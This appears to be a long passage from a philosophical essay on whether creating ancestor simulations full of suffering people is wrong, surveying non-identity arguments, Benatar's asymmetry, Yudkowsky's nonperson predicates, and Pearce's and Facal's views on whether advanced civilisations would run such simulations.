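David Boonin thinks that acts like the girl's are permissible as long as the resulting life is worth having. He attributes the feeling that they are wrong to confusion. A hard life usually shows that somebody has made a person worse off, and people struggle to keep in mind that these unusual cases are different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that philosophers who have read Parfit feel they have the difference clearly in mind and still think it is wrong to use up the resources.

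David Heyd thinks it makes no sense to compare how well off someone is with how well off she would be if she had never existed. He concludes that creating a person does not wrong her, even if her life is miserable. Some of his remarks suggest a more extreme principle, that people who control whether someone comes into existence cannot harm her by creating her, even if they could have given the same person a better life. By this principle, a simulator would not wrong a prisoner by creating her already inside the torture chamber. Few people would accept that, which is a good reason to reject the principle.

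### A worse outcome with no victim

Many philosophers instead give up the belief that a wrong act must make things worse for somebody. On the total view, for example, the simulators have chosen a much worse outcome, because the painful history contains 20,000 units of welfare and the painless world would have contained 80,000, even though no particular person has lost the other 60,000.

People can reach the same verdict without accepting the total view. Allen Buchanan and colleagues propose Principle N. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, people must not let their children or other dependants suffer seriously if they can avoid it without changing the number of people who will exist or substantially burdening anyone. The simulators in the example break this principle if simulated people count as their dependants.

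Most parents do not break Principle N, because they have no way to have a painless child instead. But some parents would break it. Parfit imagines a woman with a medical condition that would harm any child she conceived while she had it, but that always disappears within two months. If she knew this and could easily wait, but conceived at once anyway, she would be doing wrong according to Principle N, even if her child had a life worth living.

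Principle N does not apply if the simulators' only alternative is to leave the computer idle, because the two choices would result in different numbers of people. On the total view, running the painful history would then be an improvement. Agnes also has no complaint of her own under either approach, because the wrong the simulators did was not done to her. Searle accuses them of inhumanity towards the people they create, which is hard to support if the wrong has no victim.

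### Rights that a worthwhile life does not cancel

Kavka imagines a couple who sign a contract to conceive a child and hand it over at birth to be a rich man's slave, in return for $50,000. Without the contract they would have had a different child or none, and the slave's life is worth having, so the contract does not make the child worse off. Kavka nevertheless calls the couple's conduct outrageous. A natural explanation is that they violate the child's right not to be a slave, and that the child has this right whether or not it is glad to be alive.

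Woodward defends this explanation with the case of an airline clerk who refuses to sell a ticket to a man called Smith because of Smith's race. The plane crashes and everyone on board dies. The clerk has saved Smith's life but has still violated his right against discrimination.

Archard's *Wrongful Life* (2004) states a general version of the argument. Someone violates a child's right if he knowingly and avoidably puts her in a situation where she cannot enjoy it, and he does this if he creates her knowing that she will never be able to enjoy it. By this standard, simulators who follow the historical record violate the rights of enormous numbers of people, because they know the record contains slaves, child labourers and heretics burned at the stake.

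Parfit objects that someone who is glad of an act has in effect waived any right against it. A patient who was unconscious and urgently needed heart surgery does not complain afterwards that the surgeon operated without asking. If Agnes learned about the simulators and thanked them, it would be odd to insist on her behalf that they had violated her rights. But many simulated slaves would not thank them. David Velleman also thinks that a child has a right to be born into good enough circumstances, and that later being glad to be alive does not waive it.

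A harder case for the rights view is an enslaved couple who cannot escape and know that any child of theirs will be a slave too. If creating a child as a slave always violates its rights, they have violated their child's rights, yet hardly anyone would say they had wronged it. One reply is that the couple with the contract wrong their child by exploiting it, which the enslaved couple do not do. The makers of an ancestor simulation resemble the couple with the contract, because they use other people's hard lives for their own research or amusement. Parents may want company or an heir, but they seldom gain anything from their child's pain. So the exploitation account gives a reason to condemn the simulators without condemning ordinary parents.

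### Shiffrin's gold bars

Elizabeth Harman thinks that causing someone pain, disease, disability or death harms her, even if she would not otherwise have been better off. This differs from the usual comparative view, on which an act harms someone only if it leaves her worse off than she would otherwise have been. On Harman's account, Agnes's toothache is a harm, and the simulators caused it.

The philosopher Seana Shiffrin gave the best-known illustration of this idea in 1999. A rich man wants to share his wealth with the people of a neighbouring island that he cannot visit. He flies over it and drops bars of gold, taking care to miss everyone, but one bar breaks a man's arm. The gold is worth far more to the injured man than an unbroken arm, but Shiffrin argues that the rich man still harmed him.

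Shiffrin thinks it is much easier to justify harming someone to save her from something worse than to justify harming her merely to benefit her. A rescuer may break an unconscious man's arm to drag him out of a burning car, but not to give him an exceptionally good memory, even if the man would be better off on balance.

Someone who does not exist is in no danger, so creating her does not rescue her from anything. Her creators give her the benefits of life, but they also impose illness, grief and death on her without her consent. Unlike a rescuer, they cannot presume that she would consent, because she would have lost nothing if they had not created her, the harms may be severe, and she cannot leave life without terrible harm to herself.

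Taken strictly, this argument would count against every parent. Shiffrin thinks having children is morally hazardous even in ordinary cases, but she does not conclude that it is always wrong. She thinks parents take on responsibility for the harms that come with the life they impose.

Probably the best reason to resist the comparison with the islander is that the rich man damaged a sound arm the islander already had. Parents who create a child don't worsen an earlier condition of hers or override her wishes, because she had neither. Shiffrin could correctly answer that a broken arm hurts just as much in someone who has never had a sound one. This explains why the arm is bad for the child, but it doesn't show that her parents needed permission to create her.

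A child with a genetic disease suffers a harm, but Matthew Hanser argues that the parents did not necessarily harm the child, because they may not be related to the disease in the right way. This defense is weaker for simulators, since a disease occurs in the simulated world only because they put it in the program.

Simulators who can create painless lives also differ from the rich man, who had no other way to deliver his gold. They are like a rich man who could have landed and handed it over. Parents are in the original rich man's position, because they cannot give anyone life without the pain that comes with it.

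The creators of a simulation could ask for consent indirectly. They could create an adult in comfortable surroundings, describe the painful history to her and let her decide whether to enter it. To live as a medieval weaver, she would probably have to forget the agreement, and then she could not change her mind, whereas a patient in a medical trial can withdraw at any time. Her consent would be much weaker than the patient's, but parents cannot get even that much from a child before it is conceived.

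### Benatar's asymmetry

The philosopher David Benatar thinks it is always a harm to come into existence. In *Every Conceivable Harm* (2012), he defends an argument from his earlier book *Better Never to Have Been*, which rests on a difference between pain and pleasure:

| | If the person exists | If the person never exists |
|---|---|---|
| Pain | Its presence is bad | Its absence is good, even if nobody enjoys it |
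| Pleasure | Its presence is good | Its absence is not bad, because it deprives nobody |

Benatar argues that never existing is better than existing with regard to pain, and no worse with regard to pleasure, since nobody misses the absent pleasure. Existence therefore has a disadvantage and no advantage over never existing. He concludes that coming to exist harms a person, however much pleasure and however little pain she has.

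He expects people to reject the table once they see what it implies, so he argues that it explains several common opinions. Most philosophers who write about future people think there is a duty not to create people who would be miserable, but no duty to create happy people. It makes sense to regret, for a child's sake, having a child who suffers, but nobody can regret for a child's sake that the child never existed. People are sad about suffering in distant countries, but nobody mourns the happy people who might have lived on an uninhabited island.

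If Benatar is right, the simulators harmed Agnes by creating her. Her 40 units of suffering count against creating her, and her 60 units of good do not count in favour of it. Benatar accepts that the same is true of every child born to ordinary parents. Somebody who agrees with him must therefore object to the painful history and to every human birth, but his argument gives no reason against creating the painless world, provided its people suffer no harm of any other kind.

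Several critics offer other explanations of the opinions that Benatar cites. Thaddeus Metz explains the difference in duties with the rule that people may create a life if and only if it would be worth continuing. Benatar replies that this restates the difference without explaining it. Harman suggests that people have stronger reasons to avoid causing suffering than to cause pleasure. But this does not explain why it seems much more important to give an existing person thirty more happy years than to create a new person who will have thirty happy years.

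In *Benatar and Beyond*, Draper (2023) accepts everything in the table but denies the conclusion. Draper holds that pain is bad unconditionally, whereas a person's pleasure has value only if she exists at some time. Draper's example is Jane Doe, who would have some pain but an exceptionally good life. If she exists, her pleasure has value and far outweighs her pain, so her life is better than never existing. If she never exists, her pleasure has no value, but her pain would still have been bad, so never existing is better.

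The standard for comparing the two outcomes therefore depends on which one happens. Draper sees no reason to prefer either standard and concludes that the outcomes are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. Benatar would have to judge Jane's life only by the badness of her pain, which is all the two standards have in common. Draper thinks that is a mistake because it implies that a wonderful life is worse than no life at all.

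This reply is strong because it lets people keep the opinions that Benatar appeals to without concluding that their parents harmed them. On this view, ordinary parents do not harm their children by creating them, and neither do simulators when the lives they create are good. The reply does not extend to anyone who creates a person whose pain outweighs her pleasure, since by both standards it would have been better for that person never to exist.

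### Metzinger's eternal playlist

Most of these defences depend on the simulated lives being worth living, and the philosopher Thomas Metzinger doubts that people judge this well even in their own case. In *Suffering* (2016), he imagines an eternal afterlife with no new experiences, in which moments you chose from your life before you died replay endlessly in random order. He asks how many moments you would choose.

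Metzinger and his colleagues at the University of Mainz tried the idea out on a group of advanced philosophy students. For a week, a server messaged the students at ten random times a day. Each time, the student decided whether to keep the moment just before the phone vibrated for the afterlife. Each student kept between 0 and 36 moments, with an average of 11.8, which Metzinger gives as almost 31% of the sample. An average of 11.8 is only about 17% of a full week's 70 messages. The students may have answered only some of them, but he does not explain the difference. In a second study without the afterlife, he asked whether they would like to relive the moment in this life, and they said yes to just over 28% of the moments.

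Metzinger calls these exploratory pilot studies and says that the data cannot count as significant. He does not give the number of students, and philosophy students in Mainz are not representative of other people, especially not medieval weavers. Asking whether students would repeat a moment is also a stricter test than asking whether it was worth having. A student might not want to repeat five minutes of waiting for a bus, yet not think those minutes were bad. Some of the students made a similar point, saying that most of their moments were neutral.

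Metzinger suspects they were explaining away an unwelcome result. He suggests that people evolved to see their own lives too optimistically, because someone who noticed how few moments she would repeat might lose the will to go on. He calls this a speculative hypothesis. If it is true, Agnes could sincerely say she was glad to be alive even though her life was worth −20.

Simulators could learn much more than Metzinger did with text messages, because they could record every moment of everyone's life and see how much of it was painful. They could not claim that they had no way to find out how the inhabitants felt, though they might still disagree about how to weigh a toothache against a wedding.

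### How far simulators resemble parents

Almost all these arguments are about parents and governments, so applying them to simulators takes further reasoning. Steinbock and McClamrock argue in *When is Birth Unfair to the Child?* (1994) that children can rarely show that their existence is an injury to them. They instead propose a principle of parental responsibility to explain why having a child under extremely adverse conditions can still be wrong. Steinbock later argued that a child has a fair complaint if its life falls below a decent minimum, which requires a reasonable promise of things like pleasure, learning and relationships with other people.

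Most parents today do not know how their child's life will go, but they have good reason to expect it to go well. Simulators who follow the historical record know much more. If the record shows that a particular boy will go down a mine at six and die of burns at nine, they cannot say that he had good prospects and was unlucky. If his life contains more bad than good, the non-identity defence does not cover him, since it applies only to lives worth having.

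Simulators who let events take their course don't know who will suffer badly, but they create so many people that they can be sure somebody will. Suppose one life in a thousand is so painful that the person would have been better off never existing. A couple with two children then has about a 0.2% chance of creating such a person. Simulators who create 1,000 people have about a 63% chance, and if they simulate all 117 billion humans who have ever lived, they will create roughly 117 million such people.

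Large numbers alone do not settle the matter. The operators of a railway that carries hundreds of millions of passengers a year know that some will probably die in accidents, but people don't think it should close if they maintain its signals and brakes. Humanity takes the same risk as the simulators whenever it has another generation of children. But the railway's passengers chose to travel, and its operators took reasonable precautions, whereas the simulators in the example could have prevented the pain at no extra cost and decided not to.

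Simulators may also be able to give the same person a painless life, which would defeat the non-identity defence. An ordinary person seems to get her identity from the egg and sperm she came from. The nearest equivalent for a simulated person is probably the state of her mind when it first becomes conscious. The simulators could save Agnes's mind in that state and let her grow up in the painless world instead of the painful history.

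People readily say that a girl born in a famine would have had a happier life if her parents had emigrated a week after her birth, and they mean the same girl. In the same sense, Agnes would have had a happier life in the painless world. If so, the simulators made her worse off than she could have been, which is harm in the ordinary comparative sense.

If the simulators ran Agnes's mind in both worlds, there would be two women with the same beginning, and the weaver could not claim the other woman's happiness as her own. But the simulators could have run only the happier life. They would have a better excuse if living without pain required a mind that worked quite differently from the start, because then the inhabitants of the painless world would have to be other people.

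### After the simulation has started

Even where the non-identity defence works, it covers only the decision to create someone. A father who refuses painkillers to his badly burned daughter cannot excuse himself by pointing out that she would not exist without him. She exists whether or not he gives her the painkillers, and she is worse off without them. Simulators make Agnes worse off in the same way if they could relieve her toothache and do not.

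The literature on disability contains similar cases. In *Compensation for Wrongful Life*, McMahan describes a child whose condition makes its life not worth living. The parents could have had a healthier child only by having a different one. But whatever they should have done before conceiving it, they now have a child who needs help and whose condition can still be improved.

The simulators might reply that any help they give will change who is born later. If they cure Agnes's daughter of the plague, she may marry and have children, and within a few generations many people who would have lived in the original history will never exist, and others will live instead. But the non-identity defence assumes that the simulators did not harm the people of the painless world by never creating them. By the same reasoning, curing the girl does not harm later people who never come to exist. The girl,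 however, loses a great deal if the simulators let her die.

Many people now alive would not exist without slavery, because it changed who met whom and when they had children. Hardly anyone would call this a good reason to have kept people enslaved. Similarly, the simulators could not justify the suffering they create by pointing out that the simulated people would not otherwise exist. They would have to argue that simulating history accurately is worth the suffering.

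The simulators' duty to relieve pain would have limits, as parents' duties do. Parents let children fall off bicycles and lose friends, partly because children learn from it and partly because it would be oppressive to manage their every feeling. Simulators who constantly adjusted everyone's mood would be taking a great deal of control over them. They could avoid most of that control by limiting how much pain anyone could feel and for how long. A burn could hurt enough to make Agnes pull her hand away from the fire without keeping her awake for a month.

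Simulators would need to build in some such means of relief before they started. Schwitzgebel writes that a world with billions of conscious, suffering people "needs a good user interface". Simulators design the nervous system themselves, while a parent has to rely on whatever medicine exists.

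## Whether the simulators could get what they want without sufferers

Simulators who leave the pain in a simulated history will probably say that a painless one would be useless to them. Whether that is true depends on what they want the history for.

Turchin and colleagues suggest that an advanced civilisation might run simulations for historical research, for entertainment or to bring back the dead. It might also simulate many young civilisations to estimate how common they are in the universe and to learn why nobody has met any aliens. Turchin and colleagues expect entertainment to be the most common purpose, because most simulations people make today are films, games and books, although they think the average life would make a dull game. Saad (2023), in *Simulations and Catastrophic Risks*, adds forecasting. Researchers could run many versions of the twenty-first century to see how often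 nuclear war broke out, or test a dangerous invention in a simulated world before anybody built it in the real one.

### Searle's test

In his essay on Utopia or Dystopia, Searle judges ancestor simulations by the rules for experiments on live animals. In the United States, a committee approves such an experiment only if it meets four conditions:

1. The researchers could learn something new.
2. They could not learn it in another way.
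3. The knowledge matters to science and to society.
4. The researchers treat the animals humanely.

Searle thinks an ancestor simulation would probably meet the first condition but seriously doubts that it would meet any of the others. People who could run one would be unlikely to learn anything vital about governing their own society from it. They would learn about history, and he thinks historians already have most of the information they need for a realistic model of life in a past period. He considers the fourth condition the greatest obstacle, because the simulators would be creating a world of pandemics, genocide and universal death.

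However, Searle says the rules are meant to avoid burdening animals unnecessarily, so simulators could meet the fourth condition if the pain were necessary for something important enough. His case therefore depends mainly on the second and third conditions. The test is also lenient, since it was written for mice and the simulated people are human.

To show that there are alternatives, Searle imagines an American Civil War enthusiast in the far future who wants to experience the Battle of Gettysburg. This enthusiast might want to feel pain himself, but Searle asks why the simulated people around him must feel the whip or the amputation saw. The visitor would see and hear the same thing if they felt nothing. *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) imagines the games industry filling online worlds with "convincingly conscious-seeming AI characters", and for most players, characters that only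 seemed conscious would be enough. If the visitor wanted real company, he could bring friends. People already re-enact Gettysburg for fun without anyone having to be wounded.

### Understanding a process without running it

Searle also suspects that the more detail a simulation needs, the less anyone can learn from it. He argues that if simulators have to create a whole world to find out what happens in it, either the result is a matter of chance or they do not fully understand how such worlds work. His example is rerunning evolution from the beginning of life, which might produce interesting creatures. But he thinks people who fully understood evolution could work out the alternatives without rerunning it.

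But people can understand a process completely and still have to run it to find out what it will do. The mathematician John Conway's Game of Life takes place on a grid of squares, each of them alive or dead. A live square stays alive if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead square comes to life if exactly three are. These are the only rules, yet mathematicians have proved that no general method can tell, for every starting pattern, whether it will eventually die out. Saad argues similarly that even a superintelligent system would have too little computing power to calculate the exact future of societies or the climate from fundamental physics. It would have to approximate, and simulations are often a good way to do that.

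Searle's argument is stronger for a single run. Nobody has a complete record of 1863, so if the simulators let the Confederacy win at Gettysburg and it goes on to win the war, they have learned what happened in one world much like 1863, but not what would have happened in the real one. They could learn more from many runs with slightly different starting conditions. If the Confederacy won the war in 30% of them, the simulators would have some idea of how much depended on the battle. They could also rerun evolution many times, as Saad suggests, to find out whether creatures like humans would usually arrive at the same moral beliefs, or whether those beliefs are accidents of evolution.

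Estimating such percentages would cause a lot of suffering. To know the 30% to within nine percentage points, with 95% confidence, the simulators would need about 100 runs. To know it to within one point, they would need about 8,000. The real battle left roughly 50,000 men killed, wounded, captured or missing, so 8,000 equally bloody battles would cause about 400 million casualties.

Having to run a process does not mean that anyone in it has to feel anything. The squares in the Game of Life, for example, certainly feel nothing. The simulators need characters who behave as the people of 1863 would have, and characters who did so without feeling anything would be enough.

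### Characters who feel nothing

Very crude characters are enough for some research. Saad mentions a 1971 model by the economist Thomas Schelling, in which simple agents move according to how strongly they prefer neighbours of their own kind. Even a slight preference split a mixed population into separate groups. Saad also cites a 2022 study that simulated how a nuclear war between the United States and Russia would affect the world's food supply. It estimated that five billion people would die, and it did so without creating anyone who could suffer.

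More recent simulations contain characters with imitation emotions. *Sentipolis* (2026) describes one such system but warns against using its results for real decisions, because nobody has yet checked them against real populations.

Simulators who only want to re-create recorded events can give each character a script. If a letter reports that a soldier cursed the surgeon, the character curses. But the simulators can't script what happens after they change something. There is no record of what General Lee would have done the day after winning at Gettysburg, so they would have to work it out from a model of his mind.

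In *Nonperson Predicates*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that the most accurate model of a person may be detailed enough to be a person. He compares the problem to predicting the planets. Early astronomers used cycles and epicycles that did not look much like the real solar system. Later models followed each planet from moment to moment, and were so accurate that astronomers could infer Neptune's existence from irregularities in Uranus's orbit. If somebody asked a model of a person that detailed whether it was conscious, it would answer yes for much the same reason as the original person.

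Bostrom has similar doubts about what he calls "shadow-people", background characters just realistic enough that the fully simulated people notice nothing odd. He does not know how much computing power they would save, and he thinks it isn't obvious that anything could behave exactly like a human without being conscious. A shadow passer-by on a Gettysburg street would be easy to make, but a shadow wife would be harder because she would have to be convincing through forty years of marriage.

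### Pain ceilings, false memories and smaller worlds

Turchin and colleagues suggest that even a benevolent AI might simulate the past if it switched off people's experiences whenever their pain rose above a certain level. These people would be zombies during the worst moments and have bleak, false memories of them afterwards. The soldier at Gettysburg would stop experiencing anything when the saw touched his leg. He would still scream, and he would later remember the pain as if he had felt it.

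The difficulty comes from substrate independence, the same assumption that makes simulated pain possible. If it is true, the simulators cannot copy a brain's processes in full detail but leave out the feeling. They have to substitute another program that makes the soldier scream and struggle. That may be feasible for ten minutes on an operating table, since a man being held down has few decisions to make. It would be much harder for a widow's year of grief, in which she writes letters, quarrels with her sister and decides whether to sell the farm. A ceiling on pain would also allow all the pain below it, including years of toothache and hunger.

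Bostrom mentions a more extreme possibility, in which simulators leave out parts of people's lives and give them false memories to fill the gaps. If so, perhaps nobody has ever suffered, and people only remember suffering. He offers this as a far-fetched solution to the problem of evil and points out that nobody can seriously consider it while in pain.

False memories could still spare people a great deal of suffering. Simulators interested in the summer of 1863 could start that June with adults who remembered childhood illnesses they had never had. The simulators might adapt these memories from a stock, much as a film studio reuses footage of an explosion. But if they had to work out exactly what a particular man would have felt, they might have to make somebody feel it. False memories can also cause real suffering, as when a veteran wakes up terrified every night because of an operation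 that never took place. If the simulators made the memory milder, he might drink less or vote for a different party, and the history would change.

They could also simulate fewer people for less time. Turchin and colleagues point out that a simulation might contain a single person or last a fraction of a second, and that the smallest ones would need dozens of orders of magnitude less computing power. A simulation of the three days at Gettysburg, with about 165,000 soldiers, would contain far less pain than one of the whole nineteenth century. But each wounded man would suffer as much as he would in the longer simulation, and the simulators could not learn from three days what a Confederate victory would have meant for the next fifty years.

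### Whether the history depends on the pain

All these substitutes could change the history the simulators want. Suppose the soldier comes home from Gettysburg, enters Congress and votes against every war. If he does this because of the pain of the saw, then without the pain he would vote differently, and the simulators would get a different history. If the pain made no difference to what he did, they could leave it out and get the same history.

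A third possibility is that the feeling does nothing by itself but always accompanies the brain processes that produce behavior, as an old-fashioned light bulb always gives off heat. The simulators would then have no use for the soldier's pain, but they could not avoid it while simulating him in full detail. They would have to choose between a less detailed history and one with real sufferers.

Edelman (2022), a psychologist, thinks felt pain makes an agent respond to damage that it could ignore if it merely had information about it. In *On the ethics of constructing conscious AI*, he gives the example of a video game player, who can ignore a display showing that his character is badly hurt. If the game were connected to the player's vital organs, losing points would really hurt, and he would have to do something about it. Edelman also cites evolutionary simulations in which agents were better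 motivated by good and bad states that matched their successes and failures than by good states alone. This is some evidence against Hume's idea that pleasure alone could make people eat, though people may not work like simple simulated agents.

Toby, a reader of Searle's, argued that pain is crucial to learning. Searle doubted that much pain teaches anything, and compared it to the itch from a fungus, which makes a person scratch and so helps the fungus spread. But pain can affect the course of history even when it teaches nothing. An accurate simulation would have to include both the scratching and the spread of the fungus.

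*Functionally Effective Conscious AI Without Suffering* (2020), which Edelman wrote with Aman Agarwal, is more hopeful that pain could be useful without causing suffering. It relies on Metzinger's idea that a system suffers when it identifies with a self that is in a bad state and cannot escape from it. Agarwal and Edelman proposed building machines that identify with bare awareness instead, as some advanced meditators say they do. Pain would still guide such a machine's behaviour, but in the background, like breathing. They also suggested a machine that switches on a conscious self only in difficult or dangerous situations.

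By 2022 Edelman no longer believed identifying with bare awareness would work. Breathing stays in the background only while nothing is wrong, and someone who is suffocating suffers terribly. He also thought a machine would learn badly from its mistakes if it regarded them as nobody's fault. He concluded that separating consciousness from suffering would be extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible, without drastically changing what consciousness is like or how well it works.

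Neither proposal would help the makers of an ancestor simulation, even if it worked. Soldiers who were advanced meditators would probably not have fought at Gettysburg, so the simulation would depart from history. Soldiers whose selves switched on only in emergencies would be spared the boredom of the march but would still suffer during amputations.

### Testing for persons

Simulators who settled for simpler characters would still have to know that those characters felt nothing. Saad estimates that if large simulations with conscious minds become possible, there is about a 40% chance that people will run many of them without believing that anyone inside is conscious.

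Yudkowsky worries that an AI trying to predict human behaviour might consider trillions of hypotheses, some so detailed that they are people, who die when the AI discards them. He proposes a test, called a nonperson predicate, that examines a program before anyone runs it. In *Nonperson predicate*, Yudkowsky (2015) gives the test only two possible answers, "Don't know" and "Definitely not a person". It may answer "Don't know" for any number of harmless programs, but it must never answer "Definitely not a person" for a person. People could therefore use such a test without a complete theory of consciousness, because they would only need to recognise some programs that are certainly not persons.

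A test that always returned "Don't know" would never make a dangerous mistake, but it would be useless. Yudkowsky admits that he has nothing better than trivial tests like this. The makers of an ancestor simulation need a test that can confirm that a program isn't a person even when the program is complex enough to predict what a general would do, and those programs are the hardest to be sure about. Bogdan Butnaru, a commenter on the website LessWrong, adds that the test must not itself do the harm it is meant to prevent, as it would if it identified a person by running the program.

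Some theories of consciousness, if true, would give simulators a test. Edelman notes that, according to integrated information theory, a network in which signals travel in only one direction cannot be conscious. Simulators could judge every such network safe to run, but if the theory were wrong, some of those networks might be people. Simulators would also need to test for more than personhood, because a cavalry horse is not a person. A perfect nonperson predicate could correctly classify a program that simulated a horse in agony as containing no person.

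### Which purposes need sufferers

Entertainment does not need sufferers, unless the spectator wants the pain to be real. A historian cannot find out how an amputation felt by watching a simulated soldier undergo one. He would have to undergo it himself, and unlike the soldier, he could agree to it first and stop when he had had enough. Research on pain relief does need somebody in pain, but a volunteer with a moderate headache would be a better subject than a simulated person who had not consented.

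Simulating alternative histories may require real sufferers, because the outcome could depend on what frightened and exhausted people decide. Of the purposes an ancestor simulation might serve, this one therefore has the strongest case for creating people who suffer, but it is hard to see how it could be important enough to justify doing so. If historians could settle an argument about Gettysburg only by starting a small real war, people would tell them to leave it unsettled. Even Bostrom allows that ancestor simulations might teach a posthuman civilisation almost nothing.

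Preventing a catastrophe is a much weightier purpose, and Searle seems to make an exception for survival. But a posthuman civilisation worried about its own future would probably learn more by simulating posthumans than by simulating the people of 1863. Running simulations to forecast disasters also causes many disasters inside them. Suppose a civilisation of ten billion people has a 10% chance of destroying itself this century. It runs 1,000 simulations of the century, each with ten billion conscious people, and what it learns reduces the risk to 9%. On average, this saves 1% of ten billion people, or 100 million. If the simulations are accurate, about 100 of them end in destruction, which kills a trillion people. The simulators could say that they were also protecting future generations, but they would have to count at least 100 trillion future people for the expected number saved to match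 the number killed.

The simulators could avoid most of those deaths if they only wanted to know how often such a war begins. Once someone in the simulation gave the order to launch, they could record the result, make the missiles fail and let everyone go on living.

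## Whether a civilisation free of pain and death would bring them back

Searle's argument on Utopia or Dystopia starts from the prediction that a civilisation able to simulate conscious people will almost certainly have escaped pain and death. Bostrom's posthuman civilisation would not necessarily have done so. It has most of the technology that physical law allows, and no known law forbids a body that doesn't age, but a civilisation that could end pain might choose not to. A less advanced civilisation might also learn to simulate minds before it could end pain and death.

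### Computers and medicine

Being able to simulate brains would probably help a civilisation escape pain and death. Doctors could trace exactly how a brain produces pain, and a dying person could perhaps carry on as a computation, if the copy would still be the same person. But programmers might scan a brain and run the copy without understanding how it works, much as a monk can copy a book in a language he cannot read.

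Facal (2024), in *The Problem of Evil and the Simulation Hypothesis*, notes that a supercomputer can perform about 10^18 operations per second, which is around the usual estimates for a human brain. Nobody has yet cured ageing or back pain. If scientists learn to map a whole brain before they can cure either, the first people to simulate conscious humans could still feel pain and die themselves.

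A civilisation might also have a cure for pain that many of its members never receive. Morphine is cheap, yet many people with terminal cancer die without it. Posthumans might keep painless bodies for the rich, or some might refuse them because they think grief is the right response to losing a friend.

Pain and death are also separate problems. A civilisation could cure ageing but keep pain as a warning of injury, or it could abolish pain but decide that a thousand years of life is enough. It could hardly abolish death completely, because people who never age can still die in wars and accidents.

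Simulators who still suffered and died would be adding to pain and death rather than bringing them back. They might also lack the usual excuse of parents, who cannot choose to have children free of pain, because they could perhaps design a painless nervous system for simulated people well before they could rebuild their own bodies. So Searle could give up his prediction and keep most of his moral charge, since he needs the prediction mainly for his complaint about transhumanists.

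### Pearce and Lyons

David Pearce, the philosopher Searle takes as the best example of transhumanism, argues in his manifesto *The Hedonistic Imperative* that people should use biotechnology to abolish suffering in all sentient life. He thinks nobody would ever bring it back. On his website HedWeb, he answers the objection, based on Bostrom's argument, that if people now alive are probably in a simulation run by their advanced descendants, then those descendants either never abolished suffering or have reintroduced it.

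Pearce doubts that digital computers can be conscious, but he sets this doubt aside to ask whether posthumans would want to run ancestor simulations. He thinks the idea sounds plausible only because "running an ancestor simulation" sounds like research. A faithful simulation would include Auschwitz, slavery and witch-burning, and the idea sounds quite different when we ask whether posthumans would recreate those. Pearce says that if a sociopath today announced a terrorist attack as an ancestor simulation, people would lock him up rather than fund him.

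Pearce's redescription is accurate but incomplete, because the simulation would also recreate every wedding and every joke. People accept some terrible results as part of a larger project. A government that builds a motorway can predict that people will die on it, but does not think of itself as planning to kill motorists. The redescription makes it harder for the simulators to overlook what they are doing, but they might acknowledge it and still go ahead.

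Pearce has a better answer for simulators who think human life is worth its pain. Unless their computing power is infinite, every history they run takes the place of another world they could have run, such as a paradise. People look after children with brain damage but don't set out to create more of them. Nobody would choose to repeat even their last toothache. Pearce thinks people's conviction that ordinary life is good enough comes partly from a bias towards whatever already exists, and he doubts that posthumans would share it.

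Pearce also expects posthumans to have much more empathy. He thinks failing to understand what others feel is an intellectual limitation as well as a moral one, so greater intelligence should include a better grasp of what it is like to be burned alive. He finds it inconceivable that anyone who understood this would recreate the experience. But a torturer may understand his victim's pain and use that understanding to make it worse. A civilisation free of pain for 100,000 years might also have little idea of what it was like. Its members could then resemble the children Pearce mentions, who can't look after their pets.

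One reply to Pearce is that humans may be no more able to understand posthuman motives than beetles are to understand human ones. He answers that we would then have little reason to expect ancestor simulations in particular, which appeal to some people today but are only one of an immense range of things posthumans could do. This is a fair answer to someone who is confident that posthumans will run simulations. But if posthuman motives are unknowable, nobody can be confident that posthumans will have empathy either. Pearce admits that his case contains more rhetorical questions than proof.

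Lyons (2013), in *Abolition and the Simulation Argument*, applies Pearce's philosophy to a whole society. A society committed to ending all unwanted and unnecessary suffering would be morally bound not to simulate the present era, because an accurate simulation would have to include war, bigotry and torture. Lyons suggests such a society might create simulated paradises instead, and asks whether it would have a duty to create as many as possible.

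This conclusion follows almost directly from the commitment, so the important question is how many advanced societies would make that commitment. Lyons reports that some of his fellow transhumanists would like to run simulations to see how their lives would have gone had they chosen differently. The word "unnecessary" also leaves a loophole, since a historian could claim that his research needed the suffering.

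### Facal's argument from cooperation

Facal tries to show that advanced civilisations in general would be kind. The simulation solution defends God by blaming natural disasters on simulators. People are much surer that the world contains suffering than that it is a simulation, so Facal reverses the argument, starting with the suffering and asking what it implies about simulators.

He argues that they would have almost complete power over their simulation, because they wrote all the software. They would also know nearly everything that happened in it, since a simulation that nobody could read would be useless for research, entertainment or making decisions. If this world is a simulation, then, its makers know about the suffering and could prevent it, so they must not care enough to do so. Schwitzgebel reaches much the same verdict, but Facal thinks that such uncaring makers are unlikely to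 exist. His argument has four parts:

1. Only a cooperative civilisation could build a simulation like this.
2. Such a civilisation would be benevolent, and its moral concern would probably have widened to include conscious simulated beings.
3. Benevolent simulators would most likely not inflict widespread suffering on them.
4. This world contains widespread suffering, so it is probably not a simulation.

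Facal argues mainly for the second step. He argues that malevolent beings could not cooperate for long, so any cooperative species must develop habits such as returning favours, caring about reputation and being reluctant to harm partners. As groups grow and divide, their members extend these habits to others further away, and eventually to some who are not partners. The idea dates back at least to 1869, when the historian W. E. H. Lecky wrote that people's concern spreads from the family to a class, a nation and all humanity, and finally affects how they treat animals.

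Facal thinks human history shows a general trend towards wider moral concern, despite setbacks. He cites data, collected largely by the psychologist Steven Pinker and the philosopher Michael Huemer, showing that a smaller share of people die in war than in the past and that homicide rates have fallen. More and more countries have abolished torture and slavery, given women the vote and become democracies. Writers also mention rights much more often than they used to. Animals have gained some legal protection, and people already discuss whether artificial minds should have rights.

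Facal considers several objections. One is that the simulators might set the starting conditions and then be unable to intervene. He replies that benevolent simulators would build in an automatic stop for when the suffering became unbearable, though he acknowledges that this world may not have reached the limit they set. Another is that a single malevolent person might have made the simulation, but he thinks one person would probably lack the resources. A third is that the simulation might do enough good outside to outweigh the pain inside, for example by teaching the simulators how to prevent a pandemic. Facal has no definitive answer to this, but suggests that the simulators could have used characters who feel nothing.

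He also argues that any such story might be true, but each adds a detail to the simulation hypothesis, and a more detailed hypothesis is less likely. He thinks it is more probable that nobody is simulating this world than that somebody is doing so for one of these special reasons. He does not say how much the suffering lowers the chance of a simulation, because he thinks nobody can put a number on it.

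### From cooperation to kindness

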